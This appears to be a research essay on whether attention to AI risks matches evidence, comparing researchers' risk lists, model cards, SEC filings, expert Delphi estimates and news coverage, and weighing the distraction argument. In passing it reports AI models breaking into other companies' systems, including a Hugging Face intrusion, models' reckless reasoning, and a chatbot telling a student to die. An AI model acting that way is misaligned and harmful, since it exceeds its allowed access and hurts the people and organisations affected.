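The repository's staff had already sorted its risks into seven categories by hand. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort each model-card risk and each incident into the same categories three times, and kept a category only if GPT-4o assigned it at least twice. GPT-4o's categories matched a person's for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. When it re-sorted the repository's risks, its categories matched 83% of the existing labels. Both checks used descriptions of risks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it sorted incidents.

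The last column of the table gives the *attention ratio*, a risk's share of attention divided by its share of recorded incidents. A ratio above 1 means researchers list the risk more often than its share of incidents would predict.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents | Researchers' attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% | 4.5 |
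| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% | 0.8 |
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety and failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% | 0.8 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 0.5 |

The combined row covers discrimination, which accounts for 27% of incidents, and system safety, which accounts for 24%. If researchers' attention divides between the two as it does in the later, larger version of the repository, the ratio is about 0.6 for discrimination and 1.1 for system safety.

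In these results, researchers don't seem preoccupied with killer machines. Within the socioeconomic category, they divide their attention fairly evenly between concentration of power (4%), inequality and worse jobs (3%), environmental damage (3%) and the devaluation of human work (2%). The category with the next highest ratio covers people who trust AI too much or hand over too many decisions to it. Incident databases tend to miss slow harms like these, so Rao and colleagues regard researchers' interest in them as forward-looking rather than misplaced.

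A high ratio doesn't show that evidence is scarce. Job loss is in the category with the highest ratio, yet it reaches the top of the five-step scale because its evidence comes from employment records rather than incident databases.

The critics' claim has more support in a narrower category. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, a part of system safety, accounts for less than 1% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues give a figure of 2.6% for researchers, though it's unclear whether this also includes lack of transparency. In the later version of the repository the risk has 7% of the entries, which would put its ratio above 7, higher than any of the main categories. But security flaws in AI systems, a similarly narrow category and a much less dramatic risk, make up 6% of researchers' entries and 1% of incidents, a ratio of about 6, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean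 that researchers have been swayed by dramatic stories.

Developers concentrate on harms with many incidents. Their ratio is 1.6 for discrimination and 1.5 for system failures, but only 0.2 for malicious use. Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot, which seems fair, although a model card is mainly a guide for people who want to use the model properly. A developer might warn that a speech model struggles with Scottish accents but not think to mention that a scammer could use it to clone a voice.

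### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, must disclose in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used these filings to find out which AI harms companies write about. They gathered 9,001 incidents recorded in three public databases between 2016 and September 2026. In 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

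They then used Claude models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages from the filings into the repository's 24 subdomains. The main model's agreement with a human coder was high, at 0.92, on a sample of 100 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident as covered if the company had mentioned that type of risk in its filings, even if it hadn't described anything resembling the incident.

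In half of the cases, companies never mentioned the relevant risk, even by this generous standard. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. In its filings, Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the chatbot's type of risk both before and after the incident but never mentioned the type of harm that the Turkish outlets suffered.

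Companies did not mention concentration of power in their filings in 38 of 40 cases, although researchers list this risk far more often than incidents would predict. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose the harms that could cost them money. An injured driver can sue Tesla, but nobody in particular can sue over a general decline in the quality of public information. They had data on what companies disclosed but not on what the incidents cost, so this is an interpretation, though it fits the pattern well. A harm can therefore be on record and still get almost no attention from the people responsible for it.

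Companies seldom changed what they wrote in their filings after a new incident. In 1,049 cases, the company had not mentioned the type of risk before the incident, and it mentioned the risk in its next filing or reported the incident directly in only 99 of them. Yet the share of incidents that filings did not cover at all fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began to mention many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that they were responding more to the general rise of AI than to their own incidents.

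The comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It is therefore better evidence about Tesla and Meta than about the labs whose staff talk most about extinction.

### Expected harm instead of past incidents

Past incidents are a sensible place to start. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that studies security and technology, argues that tracking them gives insight into real risks and helps people learn to respond. It also finds that harm so far has been only weakly connected to how capable the AI was, since many simple, single-purpose systems have hurt people. That is a good reason not to focus only on the most advanced models. But a short record can miss rare disasters. A town that planned its flood defenses from five dry years, for example, would build none. People who worry about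 future AI care about *expected harm*, which depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

Nobody can measure the expected harm from AI directly, so for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate it. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

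The experts considered the same 24 subdomains. For each one they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert who saw a one-in-ten chance of the worst level, "catastrophic", would give it 10 points. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are. The categories come from the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

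| Risk | Category | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | AI system safety | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Racing between developers or states | Socioeconomic and environmental | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons | Malicious use | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | Socioeconomic and environmental | 3.47 | 18.0% |
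| False or misleading information | Misinformation | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order within the table means little because the scores are almost identical. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

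Researchers' extra attention to socioeconomic harm looks much more reasonable when compared with these opinions. That category contains two of the five most severe risks. It also contains three of the five that stayed above 10% with precautions: concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

The mismatch also shrinks for AI that pursues its own goals. This risk is nearly absent from the incident records, but it no longer looks trivial because experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them. It has 7% of the entries in the later repository, which is 1.7 times the roughly 4% it would have if attention were spread evenly over the 24 risks. By comparison, its ratio of attention to incidents was above 7.

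We can do the same for the main categories by assuming, purely for illustration, that all 24 risks carry equal expected harm. The socioeconomic category contains six of them, so it would deserve a quarter of researchers' attention, and its ratio would fall from 4.5 to 0.7. The other ratios would all lie between 0.7 and 1.4. They would be this close partly because the repository's staff created the 24 subdomains to organize the same entries that are being counted. Still, the exercise shows how much of the apparent excess depends on using past incidents as the standard.

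Two mismatches remain whether attention is compared with incidents or with experts' severity rankings. Experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th for severity, even though it belongs to a category that gets 3.5 times the attention its incidents would predict. Misinformation gets half the attention its incidents would predict, and experts put one form of it among the five most severe risks. By either standard, researchers' published lists of risks give misinformation too little space.

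### How far to trust the experts

These opinions are forecasts, which rank just above argument alone on the scale of evidence, and there are good reasons to suspect the numbers are too high. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and let some volunteer. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which are likely to be the ones they worry about most. Some fields also had few experts. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency.

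A little arithmetic shows how much the experts were asserting. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap. For instance, a race between developers could lead to the release of a dangerous model that somebody then uses for cyberattacks, so one disaster would count under all three risks. Even if the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be at least 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Those tournaments counted only catastrophes that killed at least about 800 million people, so much of the gap comes from the definition, though it is impossible to tell exactly how much.

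Another problem is that the definition counts a financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody as catastrophic, along with human extinction. The study can therefore show that experts take a risk seriously, but not that they expect it to kill anyone. It also can't settle a dispute between someone who cares mainly about how often catastrophes happen and someone who thinks the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else. The second person would care more about a small difference between two risks in the chance of extinction than about all the scores in the table.

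The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their comments on AI that pursues its own goals ranged from a prediction of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030 to a denial that current AI has goals. In another question, all the experts could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, and no more than 27% chose any one risk. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, followed by concentration of power.

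The panel is also not a fully independent check on what researchers discuss. The panelists belong to the same broad field as the people who write lists of AI risks, and Peter Slattery, who led the work on the repository, helped run the study. If people in the field have convinced one another of an exaggerated fear, that fear will appear in both the published lists and the panel's estimates, and the two will seem to confirm each other.

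### Faults in the attention ratio

One problem with dividing attention by incidents is that the editors of incident databases work largely from news reports. If a newspaper assigns more reporters to deepfakes, it will publish more articles about them, and the databases will gain more deepfake cases. If both double, the ratio of news coverage to incidents won't change. Newspapers could also badly neglect another harm and still appear to give it proportionate coverage, because few of its incidents would be recorded. Researchers' lists don't feed into the databases in the same way, but the incident counts used to assess them still depend on what journalists choose to cover.

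The choice of database can also change the answer. Malicious use makes up 22% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied but 43% of the 9,001 that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. Using the larger figure would cut researchers' ratio for malicious use from 0.8 to 0.4. The share for system safety falls from 24% to 13%, which would raise its estimated ratio from about 1.1 to 2. The newer collection covers more recent events, and about two-thirds of it comes from the OECD's monitor, so the figures can differ without either being wrong. *RealHarm*, a review of publicly reported failures in products built on language models, instead found that misinformation was the most common hazard.

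Ratios for small categories are especially sensitive to misclassified incidents. Overreliance and loss of agency accounted for 2% of the 869 incidents, or about 17 cases. If GPT-4o had wrongly put another 17 such cases in other categories, correcting the mistake would lower the ratio from 3.5 to about 1.75. An error of this size is quite possible, because at the error rate that Rao and colleagues measured, GPT-4o would have misplaced nearly 150 incidents in all. The high ratio for socioeconomic harm is also based on few cases, about 35.

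Some disagreements over categories reflect overlap between them rather than errors. GPT-4o filed one repository entry, about anonymous people building up fortunes online, under malicious use, while the repository's staff had put it under system safety. Saeri and colleagues admit that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks and weapons". A faked video of a politician could likewise count as misinformation or malicious use, but merging those two categories avoids the problem. Together they have 23% of researchers' entries and 35% of incidents, a ratio of about 0.7, so the finding that researchers underplay them doesn't depend on which of the two categories such a video was put in.

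Counting incidents also gives each one equal weight. The cases that Rao and colleagues mention include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, injuring workers, and an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. Each adds one to the total, as would the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which did far more to change expert opinion about loss of control. Even ten such intrusions would make up only about 0.1% of a collection of 9,001, so the attention ratio would barely change even though the evidence had improved.

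Successful prevention can also make the ratio misleading. Researchers may list security flaws six times as often as you would expect from the incident record because they keep finding the flaws before criminals do. If so, there are few incidents because researchers pay attention to the flaws, and reducing that attention to match the record would be a mistake.

We cannot use the ratio of attention to incidents to judge whether human extinction gets more discussion than it deserves. Extinction has never happened, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

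Comparing ranks avoids the division. On the five-step scale, job loss has some of the strongest evidence and extinction some of the weakest, and job loss also ranks above extinction in the news count. Researchers' lists follow the evidence less closely. Discrimination, which is well documented, appears in the most documents, but AI that pursues its own goals comes sixth of 24, even though most of those documents date from when its only support was arguments and laboratory experiments. The risks with the least evidence don't rank first in the news or in researchers' lists, though a lack of recorded cases seems to reduce researchers' attention to a risk surprisingly little.

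## Is the lack of evidence the cause, or does something else explain the attention?

Newspapers and researchers discuss human extinction even though it has no recorded cases. If the scarcity claim is true, the lack of cases is part of the reason. But they might equally discuss it despite that lack, because so many lives are at stake, because the story is exciting, or because a famous scientist brought it up. These explanations would usually lead to much the same coverage, so to tell them apart we need cases where they would lead to different coverage.

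### What each explanation predicts

If a lack of evidence causes the attention, then, other things being equal, risks with less evidence should get more discussion, and discussion of any one risk should decline as evidence comes in.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Size of the stakes | Two risks that could kill equally many people get equal attention, however good the evidence for each |
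| Drama | Vivid harms get more coverage than dull ones, even where officials have counted every victim |
| Prominent speakers | A warning from a famous person spreads, and the same warning from an unknown one doesn't |
| Commercial or political interest | Most warnings come from people who gain by them, around share sales, funding rounds and votes |
| Triggering events | Coverage jumps after something happens, even if the event adds to the evidence |

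Real cases are less clear-cut than the table because the first good evidence for a risk often comes from an event that is itself news. Suppose an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers and investigators work out exactly how. Reporters now have a story, but the risk is also less mysterious. If coverage doubles, the scarcity claim could still be true, because the event may have increased coverage more than the loss of mystery reduced it. More discussion after new evidence therefore counts against the scarcity claim but doesn't refute it.

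### Thinly evidenced risks that few people discuss

A lack of evidence is not enough on its own to attract attention to a risk. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer, so few claims about AI welfare can be ruled out, yet research documents and AI policies rarely mention the subject. Multi-agent risks get almost as little attention. For example, two AI systems managing neighbouring power grids could react to each other's decisions and together cause a blackout that neither would have caused alone.

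News coverage is harder to check because *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* put both subjects in the same category as loss of control and ordinary malfunctions. But the research and policy counts are consistent, and they are enough to show that a lack of evidence doesn't guarantee attention.

A defender of the scarcity claim could cite Allport and Postman's formula for rumour, which multiplies ambiguity by importance. If hardly anyone cares whether software can suffer, few people will discuss it, however ambiguous the question is. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the claim, because a lack of evidence would then only amplify an interest that has some other cause. To detect that effect, we would have to compare risks that people care about equally.

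Multi-agent risk did reach a wider audience in September 2026, but only because of real break-ins by AI models that summer. Hall asked security specialists about the break-ins in the *Scientific American* article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne talked about what 10,000 agents could do if they worked out how to cooperate.

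### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They describe the rise in media attention as tenfold, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before the launch and 842 after, make it a little over sixfold. Even that may be too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of their Fox News articles came from the first six months.

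Software then labeled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or somebody being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after. The number of these articles rose from roughly 50 a month to 377, about 7.6 times as many. Had the share stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been 6.4 times as many. Most of the growth in coverage of danger came with the growth in coverage of AI in general, at a time when anyone with a browser could find out what a chatbot could do.

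The study also gives some support to the other side. Two readers classified 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand. About a third presented AI as the source of the danger before the launch, and about two-thirds did afterwards. Specific abuses such as fraud seem to have driven much of that increase, but the share describing very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

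If missing facts encourage talk, we would expect that talk to be vague. But a sentence can also be vague because it quotes a politician. Ryazanov and colleagues found that references to leaders and to people making statements both became more common, and that the share of warning language tripled. The influence of prominent speakers would explain these findings at least as well as missing facts would. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused any of the changes.

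The one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May 2023, a day before their data end, so it can't have caused the rise. But it is a better test of the effect of prominence, because it offered no evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories, and says that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". If several hundred unknown people had signed the same sentence, few newspapers would have printed it. The lack of evidence didn't stop the statement from spreading, but there's no sign that it helped.

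### The Coxon episode

Others had resigned with almost the same message before Coxon did in September 2026, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views each message received. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril", which had about a million views in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. The figures cover different lengths of time, but that can't explain a gap of 16 to 100 times.

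Evidence of extinction risk was scarce throughout, so its scarcity can't explain why Coxon's resignation got more attention than Leike's. If anything, scarcity would have drawn more attention to Leike's, because two AI companies disclosed between the two resignations that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

Personal fame doesn't explain the order either. Lichtenberg notes that more senior people had given the same warning, while Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* calls Coxon an "obscure AI researcher" who had a Wikipedia article a day after the post. Support from someone more prominent may have drawn attention to the warning, though. According to Axios, it became far more explosive once Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed it. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, then echoed Coxon's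 account.

Events fit the timing of the attention much better than a lack of evidence does. In July, after the OpenAI disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Hall, Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader. New evidence therefore helped prompt the post.

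More evidence emerged during the discussion. That same week Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had earlier blamed its procedures more than its models, but now put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. On 17 September OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour. In *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026), PBS News covered the announcement and interviewed Coxon.

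Discussion of loss of control seems to have risen as evidence arrived. This is uncertain because the news counts from Allaham and colleagues stop in 2024 and views on X cover only one platform.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings did not catch on because the public was not yet receptive. By September, the Hugging Face break-in and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had changed that. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers total extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, also says some of the publicity was planned. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and a co-author of "AI 2027" appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups beforehand to spread the post, but offers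 no proof, and he thinks nobody expected it to go so far.

Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg refers to the *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it may start because of something as trivial as which accounts share a post first. If that happened here, Coxon's post might have gotten as little attention as Sharma's on a different afternoon, and we can't learn much about causes in general from one surge.

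The scarcity claim could still be right. People mostly repeated the prediction that AI could kill everyone, and the break-ins provided almost no evidence for that. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. Perhaps the prediction spread because it was the one part of the news that no facts could restrain. But extinction also has higher stakes than a break-in and makes a more dramatic story, so the surge would have looked the same even if the lack of evidence had contributed nothing.

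Attention can also grow for years without new evidence. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites work by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz on 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, ending in 2016, a decade before the break-ins. They found that concern about losing control of AI had grown, as had hopes for its use in fields like healthcare.

### What newspapers do when the facts are plentiful

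Deaths offer a cleaner test, because governments count them carefully. In a classic study published in 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic went through six months of 1975 issues of two American newspapers, the *Register-Guard* and the *Standard-Times*. They recorded how often each cause of death appeared, how many deaths the articles reported and how much space the articles took up, according to *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020). The newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violence and catastrophes.

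Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, using 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, about one for every three deaths from homicide, and 36 for every death from terrorism.

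In *Death in the news*, Isch also checked whether newspapers write more about a cause of death when it kills more people. They do, but only slightly. Isch found that changes in the number of deaths account for about 2% of the changes in coverage.

The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the share of deaths from each of 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with its share of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

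That last figure is less extreme than it looks, because almost any attention to a very rare harm produces an enormous ratio. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, out of roughly 2.35 million deaths in the comparison, so a ratio of 18,000 means that terrorism received only about 12% of the coverage.

Uncertainty about the death toll can't be the reason for the attention, because homicide kills a fairly predictable number of Americans every year and still gets 43 times its share of attention. Uncertainty may be why people talk about terrorism. Officials know how many people it killed last year, but an attack like that of September 2001 could kill thousands next year.

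Our World in Data suggests that novelty and human interest drive coverage, rather than a lack of evidence. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day, while a murder victim has a name and a story. Such drama is clearly enough to skew coverage even when evidence isn't lacking. The analogy with murder is imperfect, because extinction is novel but has no victims to report on.

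Facts can still influence coverage when a harm is new. *Local News Online and COVID in the U.S* (2021) found that the national death toll best predicted the share of coverage local outlets gave to the pandemic. Deaths in an outlet's own area had no reliable connection with that share. Over time, the outlets shifted to other subjects, even while deaths were soaring.

The United States isn't unusual in this. Hamunakwadi and Smith (2026), in *The news media and the agenda for noncommunicable diseases*, counted headlines in two news outlets in Malawi. Between 2015 and 2019, heart and circulatory diseases ranked third among the diseases they studied for the burden of illness and early death, but seventh for headlines, with 11 in five years. Digestive disorders, which caused about as much of that burden as mental illness, had no headlines. From 2020 to 2023, COVID-19 had 1,237 headlines, more than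 six times as many as all ten chronic conditions combined. Money, as well as drama, may influence coverage. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received about half of Malawi's foreign health aid and made up a far larger share of the headlines than of the diseases studied, and funded campaigns can give reporters something to write about.

Drama may affect what people read much more than what they believe will kill them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), volunteers estimated how often various causes kill people. They overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones and exaggerated some specific causes. But in a reanalysis described by Becker (2024), the psychologist Thorsten Pachur compared that early work with two more recent studies and found that whether a cause was dramatic didn't predict whether people overestimated it. Deaths among the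 people they knew mattered more to their estimates than the news did. Similarly, millions of people could read about extinction by AI without expecting it.

### Do companies promote doom because it pays?

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives agreed to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Meta and YouTube recently made a similar move, arguing in court that the evidence that their products are addictive was too weak. AI executives instead volunteer that their product might end humanity, and AlgorithmWatch thinks this serves them even better. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blames the industry for the September coverage, saying it had talked the press into repeating "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish".

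The companies stand to gain if, as Marcus argues, investors hear such warnings as advertisements. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing.

The Coxon episode fits the disaster explanation better than the marketing one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt". His denial proves little, but Gizmodo reported stronger evidence: he left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he won't profit if its value rises. Hall remarks that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Few companies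 would choose to provoke this political reaction just before selling shares.

These objections don't rule out a subtler version of the charge, that companies can benefit from talk they didn't start and can amplify it without lying. Strict rules might even suit a company that can afford to comply when its smaller rivals can't. But a company that benefits from the talk didn't necessarily cause it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats the link between existential risk talk and investment as a causal claim that needs its own support. It points out that executives are prominent in the debate but not alone in it, and that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

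Older research on AI news also does not fit the charge well. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Nielsen reports that people from industry made up 33% of the sources in British articles about AI in 2018, almost twice the share from universities. Industry had the access that the critics describe, but the resulting coverage was mostly favourable and about products, not doom.

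Historians can describe the tobacco strategy in detail because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Critics of AI companies have mostly had to infer motives from who benefits. Even without leaks, researchers could get better evidence by listing every public warning from an AI executive since 2015 and checking whether the warnings cluster in the weeks before funding rounds, share sales and votes on regulation. They would also need a comparison group, such as academics who own no shares in AI companies, because a major new model might prompt both a funding round and honest alarm.

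Commercial interest and the lack of evidence may also work together. A chief executive who says that the company's chatbot harms teenagers may be sued by their parents, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. An executive who wants to appear responsible therefore has a reason to warn about a danger without victims. If so, the lack of evidence would help cause the attention by making the warning safe to give, whereas critics usually have in mind the freedom to invent stories. This explanation would apply to executives rather than to philosophers or newspaper columnists.

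### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers have the tools to test these explanations against each other, but few have worked on the problem. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small. A better study could begin with perhaps 60 risk scenarios and count, for each month and each news outlet, the articles about each one. It would then fit an equation like this:

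log(articles) = *b*₁ × evidence + *b*₂ × stakes + *b*₃ × novelty + *b*₄ × speakers + *b*₅ × events + outlet + month

*Evidence* would be a scenario's position on the five-step scale that month, with stronger evidence scoring higher. Independent raters would score the stakes and the novelty without seeing the article counts. The last two terms account for outlets that write a lot about AI and months when all outlets do. The COVID study similarly gave each local outlet its own baseline.

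The scarcity claim requires *b*₁ to be negative. If it were −0.2, for example, each step up the scale would go with about 18% fewer articles, with the stakes, novelty, speakers and events held fixed. A zero or positive value would seriously undermine the claim.

A count of news coverage should leave out passing references. Our World in Data removed most of them by counting an article only if it mentioned a cause of death several times, and Hamunakwadi and Smith used headlines for the same reason. Attention can also be measured outside the news. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) compared causes of death separately with media attention, policy and research funding. Doing the same for AI risks would show whether a lack of evidence attracts journalists but puts off funders.

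The biggest difficulty is that the risks with the highest stakes tend to have the weakest evidence, so the analysis can't separate the effects of the two on coverage. The sample would need exceptions, such as a trivial risk with no evidence (AI-written birthday cards might weaken friendships) and grave dangers from outside AI with a long record, such as pandemics. Coverage can also affect evidence, because a risk that gets a lot of attention attracts researchers, who then study it and produce more. Using the previous month's evidence would help a little. If famous people choose to speak about a risk because nobody can contradict them, controlling for who speaks would hide part of the effect being studied, so the researchers should report results with and without that control.

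An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers decide who sees what. They could write three versions of an article about AI escaping human control, with the same headline, stakes and person quoted. One version would include a paragraph on the Hugging Face break-in, another a paragraph on experts' disagreement about what the break-in means, and the third a paragraph of the same length on the history of computing. Every version would be true, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive readers. A second set of three articles would describe large financial losses instead of extinction, to test whether evidence matters differently when the stakes are lower.

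The researchers would record who shares the article or comments on it. They would also ask readers how likely and how frightening the scenario seems, because evidence could make readers more anxious while leaving them less to argue about. If the version without evidence got the most shares and comments, that would be the first direct support for the scarcity claim. If about 10% of readers share an article, the experiment would need around 3,800 people per version, or about 23,000 for all six, to reliably detect a rise to 12%.

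Editors also influence which risks get discussed, since they decide what readers see. A companion experiment could send several hundred editors the same story proposal, with or without the paragraph of evidence, and ask whether they would commission it. Editors might well prefer the version with evidence while readers share the one without. A lack of evidence would then increase discussion on social media and reduce it in newspapers.

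## Does attention to speculative risks take anything from documented harms?

Many critics object to talk of extinction mainly because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. This complaint, the *distraction argument*, is the most common form of the evaluative claim.

### The argument at its strongest

Attention, money and legislative time are finite. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that people also take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole society can end up focused on one issue. They worried mainly that climate change, nuclear war and pandemics would lose attention. Others have made a similar argument about AI's present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources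 and legislators' attention from existing ones. *Nature*'s editors had already urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) applies the argument to international governance. It describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical issues on the agendas of influential governance initiatives, which it attributes to private interests and geopolitics. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss than a complaint about headlines, because a few people set those agendas and many others work from them.

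*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms.

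The paper finds little support for the first premise. Companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

A deeper problem with the second premise is that it assumes whatever one risk gains, another must lose. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove offensive text from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. But the paper still calls the argument largely unsupported. That conclusion rests on a few examples, and one of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

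### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then decides to hold three on extinction. If it cancels three hearings on fraud to make room, the new subject has crowded out the old one. If it cancels three hearings on banking, extinction has had no effect on the documented harms. And if the members become so interested in AI that they add two more hearings on fraud, the two subjects have supported each other. A simple ratio describes all three cases:

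displacement = change in discussion of documented harms ÷ change in discussion of existential risk

The committee's ratio is −1 in the first case, 0 in the second and about +0.67 in the third. The changes have to be measured against what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly.

The ratio uses amounts of discussion because shares can mislead. Newspapers might print 100 articles about AI one year, including two on extinction, and 300 the next, including 30 on extinction. The share of coverage on all other AI subjects would fall from 98% to 90%, but the number of articles on them would rise from 98 to 270. Any subject that grows faster than the rest reduces their share, even if coverage of the others doesn't fall.

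### The first attempt to check

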